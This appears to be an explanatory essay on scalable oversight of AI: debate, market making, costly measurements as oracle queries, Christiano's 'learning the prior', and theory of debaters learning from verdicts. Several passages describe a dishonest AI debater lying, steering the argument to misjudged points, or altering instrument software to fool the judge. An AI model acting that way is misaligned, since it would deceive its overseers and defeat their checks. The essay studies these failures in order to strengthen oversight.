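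In market making, Adv has a reason to attack its own earlier arguments, because if a lie has moved H's view, Adv can earn a reward by exposing the lie and moving H back. *AI safety via market making* would also let Adv question a saved copy of itself from the round in which it told the lie. But H must still be able to recognize that the exposure is correct, and H can't do that if the lie is about the compound and H has no data about it.

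Debate needs the fewest leaf judgments, but a dishonest debater can steer the argument to a leaf that people misjudge. In amplification, H has no reason to seek out such a leaf, so an answer that averages over many leaves may still be correct despite a few errors. But if every leaf has to be right, one misjudged leaf can make the answer wrong even if no one tries to deceive H.

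## Treating missing knowledge as costly computation or experiment

Many gaps in a judge's knowledge can be treated as computation gaps that take more resources to close, because the judge could close them with enough reading, reasoning or laboratory work. For example, someone else could learn the facts behind a chemist's hunch about a compound by reading the same results or repeating the tests. This treatment works only for facts that some amount of work would uncover, and that amount can be absurdly large.

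### From AI reasoning to human reasoning

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this view to AI reasoning that no person could judge. Human judgment is also a computation, so by the extended Church–Turing thesis, the AI's reasoning has a version that people can judge and that is at most polynomially longer.

How much this helps depends on the polynomial. Suppose the AI reasons in 1,000 steps. If the human version takes the square of that number, it has a million steps, and a debate about it is practical. But if the power is 100, the human version has 10³⁰⁰ steps.

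In another of the post's examples, the human version is about as long as all the data that trained the AI, while the AI uses fast shortcuts it learned from that data. If the data contained ten trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 76,000 years to read it. The judge in a debate wouldn't have to read it all, but an honest Alice would have to write something that long to answer one question. Expanding only the disputed steps would take less work, but that fails when neither debater can find the false step.

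The thesis also leaves out where the AI's knowledge comes from, since it concerns how fast one machine can imitate another given the same starting information. A trained AI starts with its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these hold facts much as an advice string does. A person who had only the weights could reproduce the AI's answer, but would need the training data to look for the evidence behind it. So the judge's disadvantage is one of computation only if the judge can obtain that evidence.

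### Putting a price on each query

Some facts are not written down anywhere and have to be measured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this by letting the oracle stand for "responses from nature" as well as human judgment. They count every query equally, but the model is easy to extend by letting p(z) be the resources that query z requires. Checking every step of a procedure then requires the sum of p(z) over all its queries. In a debate with a deterministic oracle, the judge needs at most the largest single p(z).

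Suppose Alice claims that an old dam can safely hold two more metres of water, and her argument has 1,000 steps.

| Type of step | Number | Price of one | Price of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and looking up records | 900 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| An engineer's judgment | 80 | $50 | $4,000 |
| Drilling out a core of concrete and crushing it to measure its strength | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 |

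Checking every step would cost $104,000. In the debate, Alice writes out all 1,000 steps, including the result she expects from each core. She lists the strength at one spot as 31 megapascals, and Bob says it is 22. The judge orders a test of that core for $5,000 and doesn't check the other 999 steps.

This saving depends on the debaters already knowing how all 20 tests would turn out, perhaps from sensors in the dam. If somebody has to drill 20 cores to inform them, that costs $100,000, and the judge's own test brings the total to $105,000. Debate lowers only the cost of checking facts that the debaters already know.

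Measurements also vary, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the oracle has to be random in most real settings. If a test is typically off by 3 megapascals, a judge relying on a single core would pick the wrong debater about 7% of the time. Averaging four cores costs $20,000 and reduces that to about 1 in 740. But Alice could overstate all 20 results by 1 megapascal each. Exposing one of these small errors with the same reliability would take 324 cores and $1.6 million, far more than checking every step once.

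The general theorem for random oracles is more demanding still. Even with K = 1, it requires about 20 million repetitions of the disputed query, which would cost $100 billion at this price. It also assumes that the judge can repeat exactly the same query, but crushing a core destroys it, and the concrete beside it may differ.

A judge can check some claims without debaters. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a protocol for checking a single prover on handwritten digits, where each claim is about the majority result over many partial views of an image. The paper points out that the verifier could estimate this majority without a prover by sampling about as many views as the protocol uses. A judge could likewise estimate the average strength of a dam's concrete by sampling. A prover becomes useful when the calculation does more than average the answers or take their majority,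 or when earlier answers determine what to measure next.

### Facts that no budget can buy

A query that the judge can't afford has the same effect on the verdict as one that nobody can answer. Chiesa and colleagues apply the two-worlds argument to a single prover. If the verifier never reads the part of the oracle that the prover lies about, the lie goes undetected, whether the verifier skips that part by chance, for lack of money, or because nobody can read it.

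The remedies differ, however. A cheaper instrument could bring an expensive measurement within reach, but some facts about the dam may be out of reach at any price:

- **Lost records.** The dam's safety may depend on how its builders treated the foundations in 1931. If a fire destroyed the site diary and the rock shows no trace of the work, no query will return the answer.
- **Facts that only the AI systems know.** Both debaters may have read the diary before the fire. They can report what it contained, but the judge can't tell an accurate report from an invented one.
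- **Experiments that are too slow or dangerous.** Engineers could wait centuries for an extreme flood, or find the dam's limit by filling it until it broke above a town.
- **Results a debater can alter.** If Alice controls the software of the crushing machine, she can make it display 31 for weak concrete. Repeating the test gives 31 every time, so extra money helps only if it buys an instrument she can't reach.

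In each case, the dam differs between two possible worlds, but everything the judge can obtain is the same in both. The last case is easy to miss because the judge does get an answer to the query. That answer establishes what the machine displayed, but the display is no longer evidence of the concrete's strength.

In *Imitative Generalisation*, Barnes (2021) notes that developers can train an AI on questions whose answers they don't yet know but can find by experiment. Barnes doubts, however, that this would cover everything a model learns from its training data.

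### Writing down what a model has learned

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that an AI's main justification for a claim might often be "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data". The judge can't check this by looking at one example. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes turning the lessons of the data into a text that people can read and use.

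Suppose D is a set of past questions x with known answers y, too large for anyone to study. Let Z be a text of background knowledge, such as trends, estimates and rules of thumb. The method gives each candidate text a score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all the examples in D.

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the text Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would assign to the right answer y if they took Z as true. The person judges one example at a time, so they never have to absorb the whole of D.

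Barnes explains the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them don't know what a husky is, and every husky in D is standing on snow. Some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. The table gives scores for three texts on 100 photographs, half of which show huskies. The probabilities are illustrative and the logarithms are base 2.

| Text Z | Prior | Log of prior | Fit to the photographs | Score |
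|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | −10.0 | −15.2 | −25.2 |
| A husky is any dog in a picture whose lower half is white | 1 in 1,000,000 | −19.9 | −15.2 | −35.1 |
| A list of the right answers for these 100 photographs | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The first two texts both give each right answer a probability of 90%, so the data can't distinguish between them. An ordinary image classifier might learn either rule, and if it learned the one about backgrounds, it might fail on photographs taken on grass. The human prior favors the other rule, because people find it odd for a breed to depend on the background. The list of 100 answers fits the data perfectly, but it is no more plausible than any other such list and doesn't help classify new photographs.

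The full procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how likely various answers would be if a given text were true. Models learn to predict these judgments.
2. A search looks for the text with the highest score. People keep judging samples so that the models remain accurate for the texts under consideration.
3. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions.
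4. A model learns to imitate those answers and handles the remaining questions.

The models imitate people only on the kinds of question they trained on. Generalizing from those questions to new ones, such as from snow to grass, depends on people reading Z.

If the judge can look up D, learning from it is mostly a computation problem, and the method gives that work to a machine. An information gap remains under the strict definition, because the old photographs are consistent with a world in which breeders use another name for huskies that live on grass. The prior makes that world unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

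### What people have to trust

Christiano hopes the method can reach *inaccessible information*, his term for information that a model has learned but that developers can't train it to report using answers they can check. For example, a model that predicts what a customer will say may have learned to infer what the customer is thinking, but developers can test only the predictions about speech. Barnes describes the likely failure of ordinary training, in which the model gives the answer a person would give even when it has learned enough to give a better one. With a good Z, the people providing the answers would know more, so a model that imitates them would give better-informed answers too.

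The scoring assumes that the answers in D are true and that people have sensible priors. The priors count for less as the amount of data grows. If the snow rule gave each right answer a probability of 91% instead of 90%, it would overtake the sensible rule after about 625 photographs. With a billion examples, human plausibility judgments matter only for choosing between texts that fit the data almost equally well.

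People also have to trust the final model. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment that a model trained on N human answers and then used on 10N questions could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. Such a model would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method only ensures good answers on average, and that developers need something else to prevent rare failures.

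Text may be a poor way to convey some kinds of knowledge. Barnes doubts that anyone could write usable instructions for predicting how proteins fold. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this part detects dog ears". A person could then use the network without following every calculation. But a part that detects snow might be labelled "husky detector" and fit the old photographs as well as a real one. The person has to notice that this part responds without any sign of ears, fur or a tail, and rate the notes as implausible.

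Z may also be far too long to read. Christiano imagines a library of books and two AI systems that debate what to predict if everything in it were true, quoting short passages to the judge. Debate is meant for this situation, where the judge has access to the knowledge but lacks the time to use it. The debate still has the usual difficulties, including arguments whose flaw nobody can find. It also establishes only what follows from the library, so a false book that survived the scoring would lead to wrong conclusions even if the debate were otherwise perfect.

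Finding a good Z could be much harder than training an ordinary model on D, and developers who skipped the search would then have more capable systems. In a later comment, Christiano expected Z to be about as large as the neural network it replaces and to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". If so, most of the original problem remains, because people would still have to work out what Z means.

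### Learning from the judge's verdicts

In Christiano's proposal, the human judges learn from examples. Lechner and colleagues expect AI's main advantage to be what it has learned, and they study how the debaters learn from examples.

In each round of their model, the debaters see a question, the Proposer answers "yes" or "no", and the Proposer and the Responder exchange arguments. The debaters can use the verdicts to narrow down which judge they face, but they never see the right answer, which is the one the Proposer could defend before this judge against every possible reply. Any other answer counts as a mistake.

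In one of their constructions, the debaters learn the right answer from the judge's verdicts. The same question comes up in every round, and there are 20 possible arguments. Either the right answer is "no" and no argument persuades the judge of "yes", or it is "yes" and exactly one argument does. Cooperating debaters can try two arguments a round and finish the search in ten rounds. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" while they search, they make five mistakes and none afterwards.

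For the general case, Lechner and colleagues draw a tree of everything that could happen in such a series of debates and use it to calculate the *debate learning dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that the worst questions and verdicts can force. They prove that the best cooperating debaters make exactly this many mistakes in the worst case, provided that the debaters don't act at random and every verdict is right. In the construction with 20 arguments, the dimension is five.

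False verdicts make the search much longer. If three verdicts can be false, the persuasive argument can fail the first three times it appears, so the debaters can't discard an argument after one failure. The proof shows that they must then expect almost 15 mistakes. For dimension d and k false verdicts, a randomized strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16dk.

In another example, the judge's verdict is correct for three out of four pairs of arguments. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the verdict is false in a third of the rounds whatever the debaters say, the chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or half. The debaters then learn nothing from the verdicts and are wrong half the time.

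The theorems don't supply facts that the judge lacks, because the judge's rule defines the right answer. If a compound is toxic in one world and harmless in another, but the judge would give the same verdicts in both, the model treats the same answer as right in both. The judge's rule could include a laboratory test, and the debaters could then learn about compounds from its results, but in that case the judge has already used the test to look up the fact.

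Lechner and colleagues also question the usual goal of winning as many debates as possible. When the Proposer is right and argues perfectly, the Responder has to lose. In the worst case, this happens in every round whatever the Responder does, so by that standard all its strategies are equally good, including always agreeing. In one example, a Responder that always agrees leaves the Proposer stuck on a wrong answer a quarter of the time, for an average of at least 250 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. If each debater instead minimizes its *regret* (for the Responder, the losses it could have avoided), the average is at most 1.5 mistakes.

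Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, one question is easy because a single verdict from the judge reveals the answer, but on all the others the Proposer may be unable to avoid losing half the time. Those harder questions determine its worst-case regret, so guessing afresh each time the easy question comes up doesn't increase it. If the easy question keeps coming up, a Proposer that guesses is wrong half the time, whereas cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. A Proposer that remembers the first verdict has the same worst-case regret, so the example shows that opposed debaters can fail to learn even when each plays optimally by this standard, but not that they must.
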